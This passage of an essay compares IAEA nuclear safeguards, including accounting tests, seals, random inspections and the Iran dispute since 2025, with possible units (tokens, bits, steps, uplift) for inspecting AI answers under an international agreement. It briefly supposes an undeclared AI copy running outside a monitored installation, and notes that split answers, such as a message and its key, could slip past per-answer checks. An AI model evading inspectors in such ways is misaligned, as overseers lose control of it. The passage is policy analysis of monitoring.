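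At THORP, a pipe feeding one of the tanks where the plant measured incoming material began to leak, and solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 SQs, escaped. Kuperman and colleagues report that about eight months passed before the operator's safeguards staff noticed an unusual discrepancy, in March 2005, and another month before anyone found the leak. The plant's material accounts gave the first warning, since several of the safety detectors were malfunctioning, but that warning came late for such a large loss that nobody had been trying to hide.

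### Detecting a slow loss

Frequent balances are much less effective at detecting a protracted diversion. At the 8-tonne plant, removing 8 kg over a year means taking about 150 g a week, which is a tenth of the weekly balance's standard deviation and too little for any single balance to reveal.

Adding up the weekly results doesn't solve the problem either. Each week's closing stock is the next week's opening stock, so these figures cancel and the sum of 52 weekly balances is the annual balance. If the weekly errors were independent, the annual σ would be about 11 kg and the smallest detectable loss about 37 kg. If the same instrument were wrong by 1% all year, σ would be back at 80 kg.

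Inspectors can look for a pattern in the weekly figures as they arrive. The best-known method is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, or Page's test. Each week, the inspector adds the latest MUF to a running total and subtracts a small fixed allowance. If the total falls below zero, the inspector resets it to zero. Random gains and losses therefore tend not to build up, while a steady loss raises the total until it crosses an alarm level.

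In an invented example, a smaller plant's weekly balances have independent errors with a σ of 0.5 kg, and somebody removes 0.5 kg every week. If inspectors test each week separately and set the alarm at 1.5 kg, they have only a 2.3% chance of raising it in any given week. On average they would need 44 weeks, by which time 22 kg would be gone.

Now suppose they use a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.25 kg and an alarm level of 2.5 kg. If the first four balances show shortages of 0.6, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4 kg, the running total is 0.35, 0.20, 0.85 and then 1.00 kg. On average, the alarm comes after about 10 weeks, when 5 kg is missing, which is less than one SQ. False alarms happen about once every 18 years, compared with once every 14 years with the separate tests.

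In real balances, neighbouring results are not independent. If staff overestimate the closing stock one week, they hide part of any loss that week and create a false loss the next. Statisticians can transform the series to remove this dependence before testing it. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (Burr and Hamada, 2013) compares a single annual test of the cumulative MUF with more frequent tests, including CUSUMs, on both the raw and the transformed series. It also allows for systematic errors, which are harder to deal with. A badly calibrated instrument, or powder building up inside a pipe, can produce a small apparent loss every week, just as a thief taking a little at a time would.

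Annual and frequent tests are good at catching different diverters. Burr and colleagues point out that tests of separate periods become weaker if the diverter spreads the loss over several periods, and they recommend a combination. Plants could evaluate their data every day or every ten days and still make a formal decision once a year, when many of them partly shut down for cleaning and the plutonium is easiest to measure. Even this would not meet the goal of one SQ at the largest plants, because a CUSUM cannot detect a loss of a tenth of a standard deviation a week within the year unless inspectors accept a great many false alarms.

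### Seals and cameras

Accounts have these limits and inspectors cannot be everywhere, so the IAEA also tries to establish that nobody has touched the material since it was last measured. It calls this continuity of knowledge. If inspectors measured a container in January and can show in June that it has stayed shut, they don't need to measure it again.

A seal is the simplest tool for this. It shows whether someone has opened a container but doesn't stop them from doing so. Passive seals have no electronics, and inspectors recognise each one by its number and unique markings. Active seals run on batteries and send a signal around a loop, often of optical fibre, so they can record every opening and closing and sometimes report it remotely. Inspectors have to check the container and how the seal is attached, as well as the seal itself, because someone could remove material through a hole in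 the container without breaking the seal.

Seals are especially useful for reactors, because nobody can count the fuel in a closed core and some reactors now run for 18 months between refuellings. Inspectors seal the core, check the seal at the annual inspection, and verify the fuel itself when the operator next opens the reactor. In stores where fuel is difficult to reach, the agency usually applies two independent measures, such as a seal and a camera, so that it doesn't have to measure everything again if one fails.

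Cameras and radiation detectors monitor facilities while inspectors are away. At reactors that refuel while running, for example, detectors count the spent fuel bundles as they leave the core. The agency encrypts the data and authenticates them to confirm that they came from the right instrument and that nobody has altered them. Instruments also report their own condition, so the agency learns about a breakdown or attempted tampering early enough to respond.

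A broken seal or a gap in the video doesn't prove that material is missing, since a worker may have cut the seal in an emergency. The agency treats such events as anomalies and resolves them by measuring the material, so seals and cameras supplement the accounts but cannot replace them. Some reprocessing plants have seals on their tanks of plutonium solution and cameras over the spent fuel pool, but Kuperman and colleagues note that neither can cover the maze of pipes, valves and pumps that makes up much of such a plant.

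The operator's process data can fill some of these gaps. At Karlsruhe, inspectors copied readings by hand from the paper charts of 25 tanks and used them to resolve discrepancies. The operator controlled the charts, but Ehinger and Johnson think falsifying them would have taken great effort, because the false readings would have had to agree across many recorders. According to Burr and colleagues, as of 2015 nobody was using process data quantitatively to meet a detection goal, and international inspectors still had no way to authenticate the data.

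### Inspections at unpredictable times

At plants with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the agency may inspect continuously. At Karlsruhe, inspectors were on duty or on call around the clock. Elsewhere the agency lacks the resources for this. Smith and colleagues explain in the Journal of Nuclear Materials Management (2015) that enrichment plants move more cylinders of uranium than inspectors have the time or money to measure. They describe an automatic station, then still under study, that could measure every cylinder.

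A cheaper way to cover a long period is to make the visits unpredictable. Suppose, with invented figures, that some misuse of a plant leaves visible evidence for ten days. If inspectors come on the first of every month, an operator can avoid detection by starting on the second. If they instead make 12 visits a year on random dates, the chance that at least one falls within those ten days is about 28%. If the operator misuses the plant five times a year, leaving 50 days of evidence, the chance that at least one visit falls within those days rises to about 83%.

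Random inspection dates work best if the operator cannot rewrite the records once inspectors are on their way. At some fuel factories, operators submit their data to an electronic "mailbox" almost in real time, before they know whether inspectors will come. Inspectors then arrive at short notice and compare the declared data with what they find. They need to verify only some of the declarations, because the operator cannot predict which ones they will choose.

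A variant of this arrangement applies at centrifuge plants that enrich uranium to 5% or less. Inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to look for diverted uranium or signs of enrichment above the declared level. The rules for these visits protect the operator's technical secrets.

The agency also sometimes inspects several sites in a country at once. Otherwise, a state could hide a shortage at one plant by borrowing material from another, and inspectors who visited the two plants a week apart might count the same material twice.

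## How well have the nuclear goals held up?

The detection goals have guided inspections for almost fifty years, and critics have attacked nearly every part of them. Some say the amounts are too large, and others say the deadlines match neither the time needed to make a bomb nor the time needed for diplomacy. Iraq showed in 1991 that a state could pass its inspections while building a weapons programme elsewhere. In Iran, the agency has been unable to apply its goals to the most sensitive material since June 2025 because inspectors cannot reach it.

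### Amounts that look too large

The best-known case against the agency's amounts comes from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental organisation where Cochran was a senior scientist. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, called the significant quantities (SQs) for direct-use material technically indefensible and proposed cutting them about eightfold. American thresholds, most of which Cochran and Paine collected, also tend to be lower than the IAEA's:

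| Threshold | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA significant quantity | 8 kg | 25 kg |
| US Department of Energy, strictest security for high-grade compounds (1995) | 6 kg | 20 kg |
| US Department of Energy's counterpart to the SQ, according to Moore | 4 kg | not given |
| US Department of Energy, strictest security for metal and other pure products (1995) | 2 kg | 5 kg |
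| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, strictest security (1995) | 2 kg | 5 kg |
| Cochran and Paine's proposal | 1 kg | 3 kg |

According to Cochran and Paine, the IAEA took its values for the significant quantity (SQ) from a 1967 United Nations document. The agency accepted that the established nuclear powers could make a weapon with less material, but treated their methods as special cases it could leave aside. Cochran and Paine replied that American designers had those methods by the early 1950s, that much of the knowledge had since become public, and that safeguards also apply to countries with highly developed nuclear industries, such as Japan and Germany. They would set the SQ well below the minimum needed for a weapon, because a state can take material from several places at once.

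The American security thresholds are an imperfect comparison because they determine how heavily a plant must guard its own material, and the guards are there every day anyway. The IAEA has to send inspectors, and by Moore's reasoning about a lower SQ, cutting it eightfold would turn a monthly visit into one every four days. Each visit would also take longer. In the earlier example of a store with 500 cans of plutonium, inspectors needed to test 67 cans for a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg, but they would have to test about 342 for the same chance of detecting the loss of 1 kg.

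Cochran and Paine report that the agency kept its values partly because of its budget and because some plants could not meet even the existing standard. They thought this made the problem worse. They imagined a small fuel factory that handles 700 kg of plutonium a year and leaves about 15 kg of it in the equipment each year. The operator can measure this residue only to within about 10%, so the uncertainty is 1.5 kg after one year and 7.5 kg after five. With an SQ of 8 kg, the agency would become seriously concerned only after about five years, whereas an SQ of 1 kg would require it to ask for a shutdown and a full clean-out in the first year.

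Cochran and Paine seem to be right about the physics, but their opponents are right that the agency could not afford the change. In August 1994, the day after Cochran and Paine published an earlier version of their report, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in a headline that the agency itself said its plutonium threshold was too high. The threshold is still 8 kg. Moore thinks that if a state can divert enough material for a weapon without breaching the goals, the agency should recognise the gap and keep reassessing whether it can tolerate the risk, but doesn't call for a particular new figure.

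Some specialists object more to how the significant quantities (SQs) compare with one another than to how large they are. If an SQ is too generous for one material and too strict for another, inspectors spend their effort in the wrong places. Plutonium compounds take more work to turn into a weapon than metal does, so the US Department of Energy's security rules set a threshold of 6 kg of plutonium for compounds and 2 kg for metal. The IAEA uses 8 kg and a one-month detection goal for both.

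The boundary at 20% enrichment causes a similar problem, because the number of SQs in a stock triples there. The problem is more pressing now that developers of several new reactors want fuel enriched to just below that level. Lyman considered the weapons potential of this fuel in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2025. The larger SQ below 20% makes sense for natural uranium, because an enrichment plant leaves much of the uranium-235 in its waste. But according to figures in Cochran's 2005 paper, a state that started at 20% would lose only about 1% of the uranium-235, so one SQ of fuel just below 20% could become three.

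The agency answers that it allows a year to detect a diversion because the state would still have to enrich the uranium. This is less reassuring if the state already runs an enrichment plant, and uranium enriched to 19% needs much less further work than ordinary reactor fuel at 4%.

### Deadlines for bombs and for diplomacy

Cochran objects that the one-month goal for plutonium metal is longer than the conversion time, yet far too short for diplomatic pressure to work. In a month, the agency's staff would not even have time to write a report for the Board of Governors and see the Board pass it to the United Nations Security Council.

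Suppose a state removes 8 kg of plutonium metal the day after an inspection and needs the full ten days to make the components. With weekly visits, inspectors would discover the loss after six days, leaving governments four days to respond. Even if an alarm sounded on the day of the removal, they would have only ten. More frequent inspections can therefore detect the removal before the components are finished, but they can't give governments enough time for diplomacy. To gain months of warning, governments would have to keep states from accumulating material in forms that they can use within days.

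Cochran also thinks the three-month goal for spent fuel is too long for a state with a reprocessing plant. The goal allows time to extract plutonium from the fuel, but such a state can take plutonium that its plant has already extracted. And Cochran reports that inspectors visited less often than the goals required, because the agency lacked resources and member countries resisted.

In the agency's defence, few states are as prepared as the conversion times assume. Safeguards are also meant to deter. A government that expects discovery within a month may decide not to divert material even if it could finish a bomb first, because it would face the consequences with a single untested weapon.

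That deterrent depends on what other governments do after the alarm, and they can be slow. The Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025 and reported it to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months later. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States (2026), in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, described the report as a mandatory step that the Board had postponed out of "patience and prudence", to give Iran more chances to comply. The Board might move faster if inspectors found plutonium missing from a state's store, since the Iran finding concerned a long-running dispute about undeclared sites. Even so, 15 months is much longer than any of the agency's conversion times.

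### Places that nobody declared

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted safeguards on its declared nuclear material. Inspectors visited its main research centre regularly and found the material in order. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, including plants Iraq had never declared.

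The agency's goals for declared material could not have revealed these plants, because they set how well inspectors should check a state's accounts, and Iraq had left the secret programme out of its accounts. The checks still had a purpose, since a state with a secret programme may also want declared material to get a weapon sooner. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel, but the war interrupted the plan before Iraq had processed any of the fuel.

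For a guarded AI, the equivalent of Iraq's hidden plants would be an undeclared copy running outside the monitored installation. Inspectors could check every answer given at the declared site without learning anything about the copy.

The agency's main response was the Additional Protocol, a standard text that its Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol tells the agency about more of its nuclear activities, including research, uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit a wider range of places at short notice and take samples to look for traces of nuclear material. Most states now have a protocol in force, but accepting one is voluntary.

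The agency also asked for earlier notice of new plants. States normally had to submit design information no later than 180 days before a plant received nuclear material, but the revised rules require it as soon as a state decides to build. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) notes that Iran stopped following the revised rules in February 2021. Iran was the only country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement that did not follow them.

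These measures have worked better at declared plants than at secret ones. Cochran quotes Miller's assessment that inspectors became far more confident of detecting illicit highly enriched uranium at declared centrifuge plants after 1995, when they began wiping surfaces and analysing the particles. A secret centrifuge plant is much harder to find because it is small, uses little electricity, and leaks very little uranium. The equipment runs under vacuum, so air leaks in instead.

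### From uniform rules to tailored targets

With more information about each country, the agency could move from uniform rules to the state-level concept. The concept's central tool is acquisition path analysis, in which analysts list the plausible ways a particular state could acquire nuclear material for a weapon. They estimate how long each step would take, decide which steps inspectors could detect, and set objectives and performance targets for the most important ones.

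Two hypothetical countries have identical power reactors. Country A cannot extract plutonium from spent fuel, while Country B has a reprocessing plant and a laboratory that works with plutonium metal. Under uniform rules, inspectors would check both reactors equally often. Under the state-level concept, they might check Country A's fuel less often and spend the time looking for signs of a secret reprocessing plant, because any fuel the country diverted would be useless for a weapon without one. In Country B, they would concentrate on the reprocessing plant, since it offers a much shorter path to a weapon.

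Inspectors can also make up for weak checks by covering several steps of a path. If a path has three steps and inspectors have an independent 40% chance of detecting each, their chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. The real chance is lower if one failure can defeat all three checks, for example if the analysts have never thought of the path the state is using.

Several governments, most vocally Russia's, objected when the agency set out these plans in the early 2010s. Tailored rules require the agency to judge individual countries, and these governments feared that politics or intelligence from rival states would influence its judgements. The agency replied in 2014 that it would rely on objective factors, such as a country's nuclear facilities and the agency's experience there, and that states would have no new legal obligations.

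Tailored targets also make the agency's performance harder for outsiders to check. With uniform criteria, it could report the share of facilities where it fully met its goals. If each country has different targets, that share could improve just because the agency set easier ones. But a state can plan around a fixed, well-known schedule, and inspections under the old schedule gave little warning of Iraq's secret programme.

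In practice, the agency still uses its common figures. Its 2025 report on Iran describes timeliness goals as a form of performance target, and the goal for Iran's highly enriched uranium was the usual one month.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974. By June 2025 it was the only non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty to have produced uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% usually associated with weapons. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives an estimate of Iran's stock of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich, as of 13 June 2025. The agency reports only the upper limit of each enrichment band, so the last two columns below, which follow from its figures, are maximums:

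| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most | Significant quantities, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg | 10.6 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 36.8 kg | 1.5 (or 0.5 if just under 20%) |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301.2 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 47.8 kg | 0.6 |

The uranium enriched to 60% therefore amounts to about ten and a half SQs. PBS reported in November 2025 that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had warned that the stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs, though he added that this did not mean it had any. By Cochran and Paine's values, the same uranium would count as about 88 SQs. Either total is far above one, so the choice of value hardly matters here.

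Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June, the day after the Board found Iran non-compliant, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. At the end of July, the agency wrote to remind Iran that the agency's goal was to detect the diversion of one SQ of highly enriched uranium within one month, and that an inspection was therefore overdue.

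Iran and the agency agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September. Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites that autumn, but to none of the bombed ones. Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution on the subject. In February 2026 the agency saw regular traffic in satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to inspect the tunnels and Iran refused. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. By June the agency could say nothing about the current size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium.

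On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that this was the first such referral of Iran in 20 years, and that it completed the procedure begun by the finding of June 2025. That finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The referral therefore arose from the kind of problem that Iraq had exposed, although the unverified uranium had become the more urgent concern.

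The Council met on 27 October. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, since Russia and China can veto any sanctions. After the 2006 referral, by contrast, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it didn't.

In a confidential report on 13 November 2026, the agency told its members that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the agency did not know exactly where an enrichment plant at Isfahan was, or whether it held any nuclear material. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy,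 2026) reports that six days after the November report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". By then, the bombed sites had gone more than 17 months without an inspection.

Iran blames the attacks. Its ambassador to the agency said in September that safe access to the sites was "materially impossible". The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported that in November Iran refused to discuss inspections while the US president was threatening further attacks. Iran also promised to resume full safeguards once conditions allowed. The four Western governments answered that, according to the agency, no technical or safety reason currently prevented inspectors from going in.

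The goals were still of some use because they gave the agency a standard for calling an inspection overdue after weeks instead of years. The safeguards agreement also let the Board act without proof that any uranium was missing. But a one-month deadline has no further stages, so it does not distinguish a delay of six weeks from one of 17 months or specify what anyone should do as the delay grows.

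Regaining access may not be enough for inspectors to account for all the uranium. The agency has lost its continuity of knowledge at the bombed sites, so inspectors can't just check the old seals. They would have to measure everything again, and it may be hard to tell uranium that the bombs scattered or buried from uranium that somebody moved.

### States that already have thousands

The IAEA chose its SQs with a state's first bomb in mind. Governments have discussed a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons, which would bring inspectors into plants in countries with nuclear arsenals. One objection to using the same goals there is that one more SQ would add little to the arsenal of a state that already has thousands.

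Suppose, with invented figures, that a state holds 40 tonnes of plutonium outside safeguards, or 5,000 SQs. Diverting one more SQ, 8 kg, would increase its stock by 0.02%. If negotiators instead set the goal at 1% of the existing stock, inspectors would have to detect a loss of 400 kg. They could do so even at a reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, where the smallest loss they can reliably detect is about 264 kg.

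But a goal based on existing stocks would give the most freedom to the states with the most material. If the limit were 1% of stocks, a country with 40 tonnes of plutonium would have a limit of 400 kg, while a neighbour with 400 kg would have a limit of 4 kg and might well refuse to sign. A small diversion would also show that a government was breaking the treaty, even if the material had little military value. And if the large powers reduced their arsenals, each additional significant quantity (SQ) would matter more.

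The same difficulty would arise with an AI held by a nuclear-armed government. Help with a basic bomb would add little to what that government already has, so a goal designed to catch such help could miss the misuse that would benefit the government most.

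## What could count as a significant quantity of answers?

After choosing a harm to prevent, the negotiators of an AI agreement would have to work back from it to an amount, as the IAEA did when it settled on 8 kg of plutonium. The IAEA knew that its amount would be in kilograms, but there is no agreed unit for answers, and each obvious candidate has serious faults.

### What makes kilograms usable

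Two cans with 4 kg of plutonium each add up to one significant quantity (SQ), regardless of the order in which someone collects them. The usefulness of answers doesn't add up this way. Asking the same question twice yields nothing new, and two answers that are useless separately can solve a problem together.

Inspectors can measure a quantity of plutonium without knowing what anyone plans to do with it. Plutonium has weight and emits radiation, and Afina and Lewis (2023) point out in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that routine inspections can detect even the tiniest traces of it. A computer can count the words in an answer exactly, but a longer answer isn't necessarily more dangerous.

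Plutonium is also in only one place at a time. If a diverter takes 8 kg, the plant has 8 kg less, and inspectors can look for the gap. An AI loses nothing when it gives an answer and can give it again, so answers have no equivalent of material unaccounted for. The custodian can also keep the answer, copy it freely, and use it for any number of weapons.

Finally, a nuclear weapon needs a minimum amount of fissile material, however clever its designers are, but no minimum number of AI answers. The United States built its first bombs in 1945 without AI, and a skilled enough team could do the same today.

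### The case against counting AI like plutonium

Specialists in defence and nuclear policy have used similar differences to argue against an IAEA for AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn give three reasons in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). First, AI is useful in almost every industry, whereas the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is weapons. Second, AI has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium, materials that every nuclear weapon needs and a few countries can control. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers move them across borders and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Third, even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI's value rises gradually with its performance.

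Ian Stewart argues in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) that it is much less clear how AI could lead to catastrophe than how nuclear technology could, and that states act together only once they agree on what the threat is.

The argument about controllable inputs applies mainly to attempts to stop AI from spreading. It is weaker against inspecting a single custodian whose system nobody else can match, though it would regain its force once a freely available model could give the same answers. Stewart's objection has weakened since 2023 because AI companies now describe particular chemical and biological threats they test for.

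Horowitz and Kahn's point about gradual value is harder to answer, because it means that no natural threshold exists. Each answer may raise the odds of a working weapon only slightly, but the harm can still be all-or-nothing, since the weapon either works or doesn't. The nuclear threshold is also less sharp than it looks, as specialists have proposed values from 1 kg to 8 kg for plutonium. Negotiators would therefore need a suitable unit to choose a number, but they could choose one without a natural threshold, though the choice would be more arbitrary.

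### Counting questions or tokens

The simplest measure is the number of questions the custodian asks, or the number of tokens in the answers. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. AI companies already count them to bill their customers.

The number of answers a person gets from an AI is a poor measure of danger. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 77 novices access to leading AI models during eight weeks of laboratory work. Their usage ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million. Heavy users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task that enough people completed for a useful comparison. The estimate is too rough to rule out a moderate link, but the study gives no evidence that danger rises in proportion to usage.

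Token counts would be even less informative for the Scientist AI that Bengio and his colleagues propose, because every answer is a single probability. An answer of 0.97 might settle whether an expensive approach is worth trying, or confirm a fact from a school textbook.

Still, a count sets a ceiling on how much information has left the system. A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit, the amount of information in a fair coin toss. A probability rounded to the nearest percent has 101 possible values, so it can carry at most about 6.7 bits. An inspector who knew only that a custodian had received a hundred such probabilities would know that they contained at most about 670 bits, but not what the information was about.

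### Counting bits about a protected question

A more precise unit would be the information that the answers reveal about something the agreement protects. For example, a team might have 1,024 candidate designs for a device and know only that exactly one works. Its uncertainty is log₂(1,024), or 10 bits. A yes-or-no answer that eliminates half the remaining candidates supplies one bit, so ten such answers identify the design.

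Information theorists write the total leakage as I(S; A1, …, An), the average amount by which the answers A1 to An reduce uncertainty about the secret S. The chain rule splits this total into contributions from each answer:

I(S; A1, …, An) = I(S; A1) + I(S; A2 | A1) + … + I(S; An | A1, …, An−1)

Each term measures what an answer adds to those before it, so the terms always sum to the total. A repeated answer adds zero. If one answer is an encrypted message and the next is its key, the whole contribution is counted when the key arrives, whereas an inspector who scored each answer separately would miss the leak.

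Bits could even yield a threshold. Suppose the team can build and test only four designs. Its chance of success starts at 4 in 1,024, or 0.4%, and doubles with every bit. After four bits, 64 candidates remain and the chance is about 6%. After five bits, it is 12.5%. Negotiators who wanted to keep the chance below 10% could set the SQ at five bits.

Statisticians already keep a budget of this kind. Differential privacy, which the US Census Bureau used for the 2020 census, protects individuals by adding random noise to published figures. With a privacy setting of ε, any one person's record can change the probability of a given result by a factor of at most e^ε. The ε values add up across queries, so ten answers with an ε of 0.1 use up a budget of 1, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.7, and the statistician then stops answering. This limit holds whatever an attacker already knows, which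 would be valuable when the party under inspection is an expert.

The protection comes from the noise, which a census can tolerate because a national total barely depends on any one person. But a chemist who asks whether a reaction will work needs that particular answer, and enough noise to hide it would make the AI useless. Inspectors could still use a budget that runs down, but without the noise it wouldn't guarantee the same protection.

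Bits also don't measure usefulness, so five bits about the colour of the casing count as much as five bits about whether the device works, unless someone chooses S carefully. And because leakage in bits is an average, it can hide a rare but large leak. The question "Is it design number 17?" leaks only about 0.011 bits, because the answer is nearly always no, but a yes reveals all ten bits.

The most serious fault of counting bits is that it ignores the difficulty of reasoning. An answer that follows from public facts was never uncertain in the strict mathematical sense, so revealing it leaks nothing. For example, the two prime factors of a large public number contain zero bits of new information because anybody could in principle work them out, yet a codebreaker may be unable to find them without help. A scientific AI would be valuable largely because it could draw conclusions from published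 evidence that people have failed to draw. Inspectors could instead measure the uncertainty of the people asking, but they would then need to know what a custodian's scientists already understood.

### Counting the steps that answers cover

A weapons project must complete every necessary step to succeed. Inspectors could list these steps and record which ones the AI's answers have helped with, much as IAEA analysts list the steps of an acquisition path.

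Biosecurity researchers already treat misuse as a series of steps. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) describe a "biorisk chain" that runs from a harmful intention to the release of an agent. They objected that AI research had concentrated on access to information, usually an early link, and that nobody had tested how this access affected later links. Anthropic's 2025 trial of bioweapons planning covered more of the chain. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a plan, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results on key steps.

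Counting steps works better than the other units when fifty harmless-looking questions are dangerous in combination. If one team's questions about routine matters touch every step on the list, the pattern is worth investigating even if no single answer is. Counting steps also gives inspectors intermediate levels of concern. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes something similar for AI companies, with warnings based on how far a model reduces the bottlenecks in a weapons effort.

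But steps differ in difficulty, and help with a step may not be enough to complete it. Hong and colleagues divided their laboratory tasks into 22 stages and found that novices with AI were ahead at 21 of them, but were no more likely to finish the core tasks. Anyone counting steps would have seen a lot of progress, even though the group produced almost no extra successes.

The list would have to group steps by route when a project has several routes to the same end, because answers covering three steps on each of two routes are less alarming than answers covering six on one. Inspectors would also have to keep a detailed list secret, since it would help anyone planning a weapon. They would have no reliable list for a weapon that nobody has invented yet.

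### Measuring the increase in success

Uplift is how much an AI's help increases someone's ability to complete a harmful task. It is the unit closest to the harm, because governments ultimately care whether a project succeeds. It is also the hardest to measure, and a simple calculation shows why.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a project must clear five hurdles and that the team has an independent 30% chance at each. It clears all five with a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Each useful answer from the AI raises the team's chance at one hurdle to 90%:

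| Hurdles with AI help | Chance of clearing all five | Multiple of the original chance | Percentage points added by the latest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24% | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.73% | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 9 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 27 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 19.7% | 81 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 59.0% | 243 | 39.4 |

Each answer triples the team's chance of success, so two answers multiply it by 9 and five multiply it by 243. But in percentage points, the fifth answer adds about 80 times as much as the first. The hurdles are identical and the answers equally good, so how much an answer adds depends on which others the team already has.

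The number of answers in an SQ also depends on the team. If an agreement set the SQ where the chance of success passes 10%, this team would reach it with its fourth answer. Specialists who already had a 90% chance at three of the hurdles would reach it with their first. Taking logarithms would make the answers add up again, with each worth log₂(3), or about 1.6 doublings. But equal steps on that scale represent very unequal changes in the danger.

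Real projects can also try again after a failure. With three attempts at each hurdle, the unaided team has a 66% chance of clearing each one and a 12% chance of clearing them all. The same AI help would then raise its overall chance to more than 99%, only about an eightfold increase. For a patient government with plenty of money, much of the benefit would be saved time.

Inspectors couldn't observe uplift directly in a real project, because they couldn't see how the project would have gone without the AI. They would have to estimate it from experiments on other people.

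### What uplift trials have found

In such an experiment, researchers give one group an AI and a comparison group only the internet. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the early experiments, including a study by the research organisation RAND with 45 participants and one by OpenAI with 100. Both studies graded written plans, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from the AI.

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues ran the test in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions, with no teaching, to complete tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI, 5.2% finished the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that chance could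 easily produce.

People who had the AI did better on some measures. About 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models helped less when participants needed exact genetic sequences and materials, which the models often got wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

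The trial was also less likely to detect an effect than its designers intended. They had assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. On the IAEA's scale of detection probabilities, 36% falls between "low" and "medium".

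Trials on computer-based tasks have given very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The AI alone often did better than novices using it, which suggests that they weren't getting the most out of it. Since Zhang and colleagues used models from the same period as Hong and colleagues, much of the gap between the two results probably comes from the difference between answering a question and doing the experiment.

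An agreement would also need to estimate how much harm a given uplift would cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Such an outbreak also depends on factors other than skill.

All these measurements soon go out of date. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million and notes that companies launched four new leading models during the trial. It suggests running large trials about every six months, with quicker tests in between. But the quicker tests are becoming less reassuring. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found in April 2026 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on its fixed-question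 tests, so a model's result on those tests can no longer show that it is too weak to help.

### The thresholds companies use

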